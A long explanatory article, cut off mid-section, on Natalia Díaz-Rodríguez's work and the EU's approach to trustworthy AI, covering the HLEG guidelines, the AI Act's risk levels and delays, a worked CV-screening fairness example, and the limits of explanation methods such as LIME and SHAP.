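# Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez and the European approach to trustworthy AI: how it works and what its critics say

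## The European guidelines and Díaz-Rodríguez's work

Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez is a Spanish computer scientist at the University of Granada. She works in explainable AI, which develops methods to help people understand why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Readers outside that field mostly know her as the first author of *Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a long review that she wrote with Javier Del Ser, Francisco Herrera and three others. The review connects ethical principles and technical requirements for AI with European Union law.

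The review is part of a larger European effort. Since 2018, the EU has tried to define "trustworthy AI" and turn that definition into steps developers can take and regulators can check. In 2019, an expert committee defined it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. A self-assessment list followed in 2020, and a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024.

### The expert group and its guidelines

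In March 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, called for applications to a new advisory body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG). The Commission scheduled the first meeting for 27 June and planned to present the group's draft to the European AI Alliance, a forum open to anyone interested in AI (European Commission, 2018). The HLEG had 52 members from universities, companies, business associations and civil society, and had no power to legislate.

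A first draft in December 2018 drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI has three components. It is lawful, complying with all applicable law; ethical, respecting ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social setting, since a well-made system can still cause unintended harm. The HLEG took existing law as given and spent most of the document on ethics and robustness.

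Under the pillars sit four ethical principles, which the HLEG derived from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and charter:

- Respect for human autonomy: AI systems should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people, who should keep control over their own lives.
- Prevention of harm: systems should not cause or worsen harm to people, with special care for the vulnerable.
- Fairness: benefits and costs should fall justly, and people should have a way to contest decisions about them.
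- Explicability: developers should be open about what a system does and what it is for, and should be able to explain its decisions, as far as possible, to those affected.

The first three closely resemble principles in medical ethics. The fourth, explicability, is new and brings Díaz-Rodríguez's field into the scheme. The HLEG accepted that the principles can conflict and did not rank them. Its example was predictive policing, which may prevent some crimes but intrudes on the liberty and privacy of innocent people. In such cases, the group advised reasoning about the trade-off and documenting the choice.

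Principles at this level don't tell an engineer what to build, so the HLEG added seven key requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system and step in.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, and there is a fallback plan for when it fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data, check the quality of their data and control access to it.
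4. Transparency: people know when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and developers can trace and explain its decisions.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers take account of effects on society, on other living beings and on future generations.
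7. Accountability: auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, someone answers for the outcomes, and people can get redress.

These requirements are of very different kinds. An engineer can measure accuracy, and privacy was already a matter of EU law in 2019, but there is no agreed test for the interests of future generations. The HLEG also did not set thresholds. Oversight, for instance, can mean a person who can intervene in each decision ("human-in-the-loop"), a person who monitors the system as it runs ("human-on-the-loop"), or a person who decides whether and when to use it ("human-in-command"). These options give people very different amounts of control, and whoever applies the guidelines must choose among them.

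The 2019 document ended with a draft assessment list, which organisations tried out from June to December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The HLEG presented the revised version, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. It turns the seven requirements into questions that developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) answer about their own systems, without outside checks.

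### The AI Act's four levels of risk

The guidelines are voluntary, but the AI Act is compulsory. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, with heavier duties for higher levels.

The Act's highest risk level covers unacceptable uses, which it bans. The European Commission lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps. The list also includes predicting individual criminal offences, so lawmakers used a ban to settle a conflict that the HLEG had left to judgement. The second level, high risk, includes CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam marking, robot-assisted surgery and the assessment of evidence by police. A third level, which the Commission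 calls "transparency risk" and the Council "limited risk", covers systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with generated content. All other systems, such as spam filters and video games, carry no new duties. The Commission places the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU at this lowest level. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products, have separate rules.

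Most of the obligations apply to high-risk systems. Providers will have to assess and reduce risks, use good data to limit discrimination, log the system's activity, document it, inform deployers, arrange human oversight, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties clearly reflect the HLEG's influence, since nearly all of them have a counterpart among its seven key requirements. Societal and environmental well-being is the one requirement missing from the Commission's list of duties.

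None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the "AI Omnibus", entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 in sensitive areas such as employment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Commission's reason is that companies need standards and other support tools first. The part of the Act that most resembles the 2019 guidelines will therefore start to apply more than eight years after the HLEG presented them.

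### From smart rooms and robots to explanations

Díaz-Rodríguez came to this subject from engineering. According to her website, she took a master's degree in computer engineering at Granada in 2010, a second in soft computing in 2012, and a double doctorate in 2015 from Granada and Åbo Akademi University in Turku, Finland. Her early papers, listed on DaSCI's *Natalia Díaz Rodríguez*, deal with "smart spaces", rooms whose sensors feed software that tries to recognise what the occupants are doing. She modelled behaviour with fuzzy ontologies, which are formal maps of concepts in which something can partly belong to a category. Several of the papers concern how nurses fill medication trays on hospital wards.

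This was symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements that a person can read. She then spent four years as an assistant professor at the robotics laboratory of ENSTA Paris, an engineering school, and worked with the Flowers team at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. There she worked on neural networks, which store what they learn as numerical weights that nobody can read directly. She studied continual learning, which aims to teach a network one task after another without it losing the earlier ones, and state representation learning, in which a robot has to extract from raw sensor data the few variables that matter for its next action. She also worked at CERN and Philips Research, and with a NASA research programme on realistic satellite images of future floods.

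She then returned to Granada after eleven years abroad and joined DaSCI, the Andalusian Research Institute in Data Science and Computational Intelligence, which the universities of Granada, Jaén and Córdoba run together. Her website still describes her as a postdoctoral researcher, but that looks out of date, since the University of Granada's publication record from 2024 lists her as *profesora titular*, a permanent post roughly equal to associate professor.

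An EU Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship funded RRR-XAI ("right for the right reasons" explainable AI), the project that best shows how the two halves of her training fit together. *Untangling the complexity of deep learning*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the problem. A neural network that predicts COVID-19 from chest X-rays may be relying on parts of the image outside the lungs. For example, if most of the COVID patients in the training data came from one hospital that labels its films distinctively, the network can learn to recognise the hospital. It will then score well on test images from the same collection but badly on images from elsewhere.

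An accuracy test won't catch this if the test data share the flaw. Someone has to find out what the network relied on, which is the practical case for explainability as a safety measure. In the project's statement of objectives, Díaz-Rodríguez proposed using experts' knowledge of the domain as supporting evidence for a model's output, and combining neural networks with symbolic methods to produce explanations in ordinary language. A wrong answer could hurt someone in both of her test cases, the X-rays and the detection of weapons in images of crowds and from alarm systems.

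Her next grant was for work aimed at auditors rather than doctors or security guards. The BBVA Foundation, the charitable arm of a Spanish bank, gave her one of its Leonardo grants in 2022. On *Media*, a page that collects her press coverage, Díaz-Rodríguez gives the title of this line of research as "IA2: explainable artificial intelligence as an interface for algorithmic auditing". It concerns tools that can verify that AI systems are ethical and legal and respect fundamental rights.

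An auditor who opens up a neural network finds only numbers, with no rule to compare with the law. Explanation methods would serve as the "interface" between the auditor and the network. In credit scoring, on which Díaz-Rodríguez has also published, an auditor might ask which facts about an applicant counted most towards a refusal, and then check whether the lender may lawfully use them. The HLEG's scheme places explanation under transparency and auditing under accountability; IA2 uses explanation to support auditing. She told a newspaper at the time that explainability is a means to trustworthy AI. An explanation is therefore only as useful as it is accurate about the model, and the auditor needs some way to check that accuracy too.

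In December 2022 the newspaper IDEAL de Granada ran an interview with Díaz-Rodríguez under the headline that AI products will come with a leaflet, as medicines do. (DaSCI (2022) translated the Spanish *prospecto* as "prospectus", but here the word means the leaflet in a box of medicine.) The comparison is only a headline, but it fits the European approach rather well. A leaflet tells the user what a product is for, how to use it and what may go wrong, and the AI Act will require something similar from providers of high-risk systems. But patients trust the leaflet mainly because the medicine has been through clinical trials and a regulator can refuse approval, and an equivalent of those trials is harder to produce for AI than a leaflet.

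### A school with shared texts

The people around this work can fairly be called a school because they write together. The University of the Basque Country's publication record listed eight joint publications by Díaz-Rodríguez and Del Ser, who teaches there, as of mid-2024, and Granada's listed five with Herrera, a senior professor there. Del Ser and Herrera are also co-authors of the 2020 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, taxonomies, opportunities and challenges toward responsible AI*. The 2023 review adds Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, as a co-author.

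DaSCI's research page *Trushworthy Artificial Intelligence* (the spelling is the institute's) opens with the same sentence as the abstract of the 2023 review. The sentence is about seven technical requirements and three pillars, both of which come from the HLEG. DaSCI also says on the page that it works on auditing tools partly because of the need to comply with the AI Act.

Díaz-Rodríguez, Herrera and Del Ser were not members of the HLEG, but Coeckelbergh and Raja Chatila were. Chatila, a French roboticist, co-wrote the 2020 survey and a later tutorial that Díaz-Rodríguez directed. The committee and the Granada group are therefore linked by people as well as documents.

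Funding is the other link between Díaz-Rodríguez's work and the European approach. Besides her fellowship, much larger sums go to the field as a whole. In September 2026 the University of Granada and 30 other organisations from 14 countries launched CEREBRA-AI, a four-year project with almost €15 million from the EU's research programme. Canal UGR's *La Universidad de Granada participa en CEREBRA-AI* (2026) describes its aim as AI that is trustworthy, explainable and "aligned" with European rules. In alignment research, the same word refers to the goals a system pursues rather than to legal compliance.

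The school has ties outside Europe. Marcos López de Prado, who co-wrote the 2023 review, has posts at Cornell University and in Abu Dhabi, and ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, runs a summer school on responsible AI with DaSCI. Still, the public institutions that write the rules also fund much of the research meant to help people meet them. So when a guideline, a review and an institute's website agree on the seven requirements, they are mostly not independent sources.

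The opinion has spread widely. By May 2026, the 2023 review had 584 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. The 2020 survey has thousands of citations.

### Her own statements about risk

Díaz-Rodríguez has said little publicly in her own name about the risks of AI. The newest datable item on her press page is from around New Year 2023, and the talks on her website stop in September 2022. Her website is neglected, so it is weak evidence of what she thinks, but no interview from 2025 or 2026 provides her more recent views.

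Her statements concern harm that products have already done. In a talk in Granada, she described a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist messages within a day on Twitter, software that judged gender from faces and worked for white men but failed for black women, and the Google photo service that labelled a young man's friends as gorillas. Her more recent papers address related problems, with a method for detecting the concepts that bias an image model and a study of disagreement among the people who help to train one.

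Her fullest recent statement is a modest one about explanations. "Sometimes explanations are not satisfactory or easily validated," she said in DaSCI's 2024 announcement of the tutorial, *UGR coordinates a manual on explainable artificial intelligence*. She gave the example of explanations that do not match the language of the expert who has to use them, and added that much research remained to be done. The only source for her views on the long-term future of AI is the closing debate of the 2023 review, where she and five co-authors conclude that regulation is key to reaching a consensus among the opposing views. It is impossible to tell how much of that conclusion is hers.

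## How principles become requirements and audits

The HLEG set no thresholds for its seven requirements, and Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues devote much of their 2023 review to trying to supply the missing steps. They write that principles and lists of ethical considerations "are not sufficient", because a gap remains between them and the technology, the standards and the law. Their framework for closing it has several stages. An ethical principle leads to a requirement, and engineers look for methods that meet it. Part of the requirement becomes a legal duty for high-risk systems. Auditors check the system before it goes on sale, and the provider monitors it afterwards.

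Before the review appeared, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made a well-known objection to relying on principles in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He compared AI with medicine, whose principles resemble the European ones. He argued that doctors can work from a few broad principles because medicine also has a common aim and a duty to put the patient first, long-standing professional norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that hold doctors to account. AI development had nothing comparable. Mittelstadt also warned that people who agree on a word like "fairness" may disagree deeply about what fairness requires, and that their agreement can hide this.

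The European approach supplies some of what is missing, through the AI Act's legal penalties and the practical methods collected in the review. But neither gives developers anything like a doctor's duty to a patient. A company that sells recruitment software works for the employer, not the rejected applicants.

### A worked example: sorting CVs

Recruitment is a good test of the framework. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives hiring as an example of a decision where it may be hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. In an invented case, a company sells software that picks candidates for interview from their CVs, and in a trial it selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women.

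The HLEG's principle of fairness covers this case, but it yields no number, and the company could sincerely endorse it without changing anything.

The next stage is the requirement. For each of the seven, the review sets out what it means, why it matters and how developers can meet it. Under "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", the "what" includes avoiding unfair bias and involving the people affected. The "why" is that a model trained on biased data can push vulnerable groups further to the margins. The "how" is a catalogue of techniques, which engineers can apply at three points:

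- Before training, the company could rebalance the CVs from which the model learns.
- During training, it could penalise the model for selecting men and women at different rates.
- After training, it could adjust the model's scores or decisions.

The company has to compare selection rates to know whether any of this is necessary. The rates are 30% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.60. The overall rate of 24% would hide this gap, which is why the review recommends that developers break results down by the features that affect performance. But the sample is small. If the software favoured neither sex, a gap this large would still appear by chance in about one trial in twenty, so the company should test more applicants.

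If the larger trial gives the same ratio, whether 0.60 counts as a failure can depend on which notion of fairness is used. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe several but don't choose between them or set a pass mark. Imagine that 50 of the men and 30 of the women were qualified for the job, and that the software picked only qualified people, selecting 60% of the qualified men (30 of 50) and 60% of the qualified women (18 of 30). One of the notions in the review is equality of odds, which here means that equally qualified people have the same chance of selection whatever their sex. The software fully meets that standard but falls well short of equal selection rates.

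As long as the share of qualified applicants differs between the sexes, no software that does better than chance can satisfy both measures. If the company raised the number of women selected to 24, the ratio would rise to 0.80, but the software would then pick 80% of qualified women and 60% of qualified men. The count of qualified people may also be wrong. If it comes from past decisions by managers who underrated women, a perfect score on equality of odds only means that the software has copied their error.

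So someone has to choose the measure, and the company has an interest in choosing one on which it does well. The review warns about "fairwashing", in which a developer uses a fairness metric or an explanation to give the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

US regulators have a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. EU discrimination law has no general equivalent. It forbids practices that look neutral but put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. Courts decide case by case, which is more flexible than the US rule but much harder to build into a test.

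ALTAI, the HLEG's self-assessment list, doesn't settle the matter either. Its questions on fairness include whether developers considered other definitions before choosing their own and whether they have metrics for the one they chose. The company could answer yes to all of them and still sell the software with a ratio of 0.60. In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), Charles Radclyffe, Mafalda Ribeiro and Robert Wortham found a gap between ALTAI's high-level principles and the practical support that people who build and sell AI need. They suggested borrowing from the way companies report on environmental and social matters. The HLEG designed ALTAI to make an organisation think about its own system, which a list of questions can do, and the list is a problem only when someone treats a completed copy as proof that the system is trustworthy.

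### The legal duties

CV-sorting software is high-risk under the AI Act, so from December 2027 the company will also have legal duties. Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for the system itself. The right-hand column applies them to the invented case.

| Article | Subject | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify unfair rejection as a risk, reduce it, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
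| 10 | Data and data governance | Examine the training CVs for bias and correct it |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the software and its tests so that authorities can assess it |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Make the software log its activity |
| 13 | Transparency | Tell employers how well the software performs and where it fails |
| 14 | Human oversight | Enable a recruiter to check and override its choices |
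| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keep it reliable when CVs change in style or applicants try to trick it |

This is a real advance on ALTAI because the company must look for bias, document what it finds and show the file to a regulator on request, or face penalties. The file would probably include the ratio of 0.60, but none of the seven articles requires the company to calculate that ratio or sets a minimum for it.

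The duties can also fall on a company that never meant to build AI. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that someone who adapts a ready-made product such as ChatGPT, or uses it for a new purpose, can become responsible for the consequences as a provider. An employer who sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider this way.

### Responsible AI systems and the place of robustness

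The review's main conceptual proposal is the "responsible AI system", which it defines as one that is auditable and accountable during design, development and use, "according to specifications and the applicable regulation" of its field of use. Auditability means that an auditor can check the system against the rules of its sector, general AI law and the specifications of the particular application. Accountability means establishing who is liable for decisions based on the system's output, once an audit has checked compliance.

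Responsibility in this sense is narrower than trustworthiness, and it varies with the field. Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors cite a blueprint from the Coalition for Health AI, a group that proposes guidance for AI in healthcare. The blueprint covers safety, fairness and privacy, but doesn't explicitly mention environmental well-being or reproducibility. They take this as evidence that different fields call for different degrees of compliance with the seven requirements.

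An auditor can apply the definition, but nearly all its content comes from rules that other people write. If the rules on recruitment don't cover selection ratios, the CV software can be a responsible AI system with a ratio of 0.60 or even 0.30.

The review's claim that requirements such as robustness and sustainability "are not relevant to responsibility" is hard to defend. It may hold for sustainability, which has no counterpart in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, but it can't hold for robustness in a high-risk system. Article 15 requires robustness, and the review's definition of a responsible AI system requires compliance with applicable regulation, so a high-risk system that isn't robust can't meet that definition.

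The review also says that auditability may require measures to guarantee technical robustness. It presents a scale of robustness from 0 to 5, on which a system at level 4 is provably robust to all known risks and level 5 adds alignment with human values and feedback from users. The review says that high-risk applications should aim for level 5, which is far more than the law demands, since Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level.

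The most charitable reading is that they were separating accountability from robustness. People can hold a company to account whether its software is fragile or solid, so robustness isn't part of what accountability means. The requirement for robustness comes from the law of the field. On that reading, the problem is the sentence's wording rather than the framework, but a reader who took the sentence literally would leave out the legal duty to make software robust.

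In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues discuss robustness in more detail and keep the definition almost word for word. Díaz-Rodríguez isn't an author, but four of the six authors also worked on the 2023 review. The researchers say that a responsible AI system should recognise inputs unlike anything in its training data and either warn the user or decline to give a prediction. They also want developers to define an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions under which a system works safely. For the CV software, this might include the languages, countries and types of job the company has tested it on. The software might then send a CV from someone with a military career to a human recruiter instead of giving it a low score.

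### Audits before and after sale

In the review's scheme, audits take place in a regulatory sandbox, where a developer tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators used sandboxes before AI regulators did. Sandboxes are attractive because the developer finds out what compliance involves and the regulator sees how the technology behaves before it reaches the public. A sandbox can suspend certain rules for the experiment, but participants remain liable for any harm.

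The review describes the European approach as involving "a required pre-market use of regulatory sandboxes", but the final Act requires only that member states provide them. Developers can choose whether to apply, so the CV company could go to market without entering one.

The company in the example must still complete a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets its legal requirements before sale. The review cites a German standardisation roadmap that divides this assessment into calibration, inspection, audit, validation and verification. For recruitment software, Article 43 of the Act provides for "internal control", meaning that the provider assesses its own product instead of sending it to an outside laboratory. The company would therefore choose the fairness measure, decide what result is good enough, and certify that its product had achieved that result.

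The lack of an official pass mark is the weakest point in the chain, and the fault lies more with the law than with the review. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues recommend that independent and impartial bodies assess systems in sandboxes periodically during their lifetime. An outside auditor wouldn't have an official pass mark either, but would have less reason to pick a convenient one.

After the sale, the provider has to follow a monitoring plan and document how the system performs. Providers must report serious incidents, and national authorities can demand corrective action. Monitoring could give the CV company a new selection ratio every month if someone records the applicants' sex. These ratios might be more informative than the original trial, because the mix of applicants changes and real recruiters may not follow the software's advice. But again, the Act sets no ratio at which the company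 must act.

The 2023 review called sandboxes "still far from maturity" and said the steps for implementation within a given field often remained under-specified. Two years later, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues wrote that practical frameworks for trustworthy AI were "not yet a reality".

Spain has since finished the pilot sandbox that the review mentioned as a work in progress. In June 2026, El Derecho's *España concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial de Europa* (2026) reported that the pilot had concluded successfully and described it as the first AI sandbox in the EU. Its completion shows that a country can run a sandbox, but not whether audits in one catch problems that a company's own checks miss. Every member state should have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in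 October 2026.

### Missing standards and a later deadline

If the law doesn't set the metric or the pass mark, they are most likely to be in a harmonised standard, a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If a provider follows the standard, its system is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Providers may comply in other ways, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

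The standards for high-risk AI are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, according to the European Parliament timeline. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties partly because of the delay.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the publication of the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October 2026. It tells a company how to organise its work, for example who signs off a test and who keeps the records. This is useful, but a well-run company can still produce a poor result and document it carefully. The other standards were still in development in October, a little over a year before the duties are due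 to apply to recruitment software.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who criticizes the postponement, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained more time. The CV example suggests that a duty can be both demanding and vague. After doing the work that seven articles require, the company still doesn't know whether 0.60 is acceptable. A numerical threshold would make its task easier and protect applicants better.

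Choosing that number is a political decision, however, because it settles how much unequal treatment society will tolerate and from whom. Standards bodies are an odd place to make it, because they are private organisations whose committees draw mainly on technical experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. She made the request on 27 November, so any effect on the standards is still to come.

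### Acceptable risk and trust

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2023), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that even if all the standards arrived and the CV software met every one, that wouldn't make it trustworthy. They object that the Act treats two different judgements as one. Experts can judge whether a risk is acceptable, but their approval doesn't settle whether an AI system deserves trust in the society that uses it.

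Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report this objection near the end of their review, along with the four difficulties that Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt see for the Commission, mainly in the public sector. Nobody knows for certain what makes people trust a public institution that uses AI. People may trust a system more or less than it deserves. Hidden behavioural factors influence which risks they accept. The institutions and the public need impartial intermediaries between them. Trying to engineer trust may even backfire.

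The review responds briefly, calling these problems "curves in the road" and restating the belief that regulation can bring the opposing sides together. That doesn't answer the objection, which is about what regulation can certify, not whether to regulate.

A better reply is that every safety law has to draw a line somewhere, and nobody thinks a certified lift is free of risk. If officials presented conformity as a minimum standard, without calling it "trustworthy", most of the confusion would go away. But since 2019 the EU has called its whole programme "trustworthy AI".

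Even as a minimum standard, though, the assessment depends on who decides what risk is acceptable. Engineers mostly agree on what counts as a lift failure, and the manufacturer has strong reasons to avoid one. Under Article 9, the CV company judges whether its own software's remaining risk is acceptable, but the women the software wrongly rejects bear that risk. They may never find out that the software rejected them, and they have no part in deciding that 0.60 was good enough.

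## What explanations can and cannot show about a model

If one of the rejected women did find out about the software, she would probably ask why it turned her down. A recruiter or an auditor might ask the same question but need a different answer from hers. The applicant would want to know what she could change, while the auditor would want to know whether the software puts women in general at a disadvantage.

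In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019; journal publication 2020), Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues define explainable AI as AI that gives a particular audience "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". Taken literally, this definition would allow an explanation that is clear but false. Elsewhere they describe an explanation as an interface that must be both accurate and comprehensible, and accuracy is harder to achieve. Researchers call this accuracy faithfulness, meaning the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output.

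Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if people can understand it without a separate explanation. This can mean that someone could work through the whole calculation, that each part makes sense, or at least that mathematicians can analyse how the model will behave. A points system that awards two points per year of experience meets all three criteria. A system with thousands of rules fails the first, even if each rule is clear, because nobody could work through them all.

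Deep neural networks aren't transparent in any of these ways, so developers use a separate method after training to produce what is called a post-hoc explanation. Someone has to check this explanation because it can misdescribe the model. A points system doesn't have this problem because it is its own explanation.

### How LIME explains one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, one of the best-known post-hoc methods. It explains a single output by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one on similar inputs. Suppose the CV software gives an applicant a score of 0.35. LIME would then work like this:

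1. List the words in the CV, so that a person can read the eventual explanation whatever format the software uses internally.
2. Make thousands of altered copies of the CV, each with some words deleted at random.
3. Run the software on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the weighted scores, using only a handful of words, each with a positive or negative number.

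The result might be "Java +0.10, netball −0.08". This would matter to a recruiter because most netball players in many countries are women, so the software may be penalising women even if no CV states the applicant's sex.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model, x is the case to explain and π_x measures how close each altered copy is to x. L is the error of the imitation: for each copy, take the difference between the two models' scores, square it, multiply by the closeness, and add up the results. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the version for text, the penalty is infinite for any formula with more than K words, so K is a hard limit. Raising K lets g imitate f more closely but gives the recruiter more to read.

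Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts they had held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also acknowledges the method's limits. An explanation made of image patches can't account for a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. If the model behaves very irregularly even for inputs close to the one being explained, no short formula will imitate it well. LIME can at least estimate its own error on the altered copies of the input, and an auditor should insist on seeing that estimate.

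### Why an attribution of +0.5 can mislead

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two other popular methods, compare a case with a baseline, such as a typical applicant, and divide the difference in score among the features. Both are "complete", meaning the attributions must add up to exactly that difference. Completeness can mislead someone who wants to know how the score would change if a feature changed a little.

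Take two invented programs that look only at years of experience:

| Years of experience | Score from program A | Score from program B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 (the applicant) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The applicant scores 0.5 above the baseline in both programs, and experience is the only feature, so any complete method attributes +0.5 to it. But another year of experience would raise the score under program A and lower it under program B. The +0.5 correctly describes how this applicant differs from the baseline, but it doesn't show how more experience would change the score, which is what most applicants want to know.

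Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and also "linear": if a model just adds up a separate score for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.
- The feature can vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
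- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

For any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling, no rule based on the attribution alone does better than guessing in the worst case. The rule's specificity is at most 1 minus its sensitivity. If it catches every falling model at least 80% of the time, it also gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time on some rising models.

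The proof works much like the table. The attribution depends on how the model behaves as far out as the baseline, so someone can change the model outside the range to give the attribution any value they like, without changing how the model behaves inside the range.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, and it concerns the worst case, so the methods it does cover might work better on networks trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on the images.

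Their remedy is to change the input, run the model again and see how the output changes. For ten features of a fairly smooth model, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That many runs would be a lot for an applicant, but manageable for an auditor with access to the CV software. An auditor who suspects that "netball" counts against people can delete the word from a few thousand CVs and compare the scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, but also shows that attributing scores to groups of features can succeed where attributing them to single features fails.

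### Flaws that nobody suspects

Rerunning the model only helps an auditor who already suspects a particular flaw. The newsgroup example suggests that explanations can also reveal flaws nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using a set-up that closely resembles the hospital-label problem in Díaz-Rodríguez's fellowship project.

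The researchers planted false cues in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They classed a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the category paired with that cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal if each cue did so less than 10% of the time. They repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The explanations they tested were heatmaps of important pixels, scores for concepts that a person can name, and rankings of the most influential training images.

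When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the heatmaps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to a perfect explanation ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps for normal models, which ignored the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61. When the researchers looked only at images without the cue, as someone unaware of it might, none of the three kinds of explanation reliably separated flawed models from normal ones. Heatmaps and concept scores worked poorly for the blur even when the researchers knew about it.

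The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For a flawed model, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with one, so explanations made people warier but not enough to reject the model. Among people warned about possible false cues, only those shown concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

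*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) questions this finding. It proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some of them may detect unknown cues. The experiments behind that finding also used image classifiers that are now old. Still, they set a good standard of proof, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each model and could check whether the explanation revealed it.

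### The Granada group's answers

Díaz-Rodríguez and her colleagues have tried several ways around these problems. In *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (2021), Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues compared what a network based its decisions on with what experts base theirs on. They used 1,092 photographs of historic façades in four styles, on which art experts had marked 4,583 architectural elements of 14 kinds. A knowledge graph linked each kind of element to the styles it is typical of. For example, it linked horseshoe arches to Hispanic-Muslim buildings.

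Their network first detects the elements in a photograph, and then a small second stage predicts the style from the list of elements. SHAP estimates how much each element counted for or against each style. The researchers' measure, SHAP GED, counts the links that disagree with the experts' graph, so lower is better. They also tried four ways of penalising the network for such disagreements during training:

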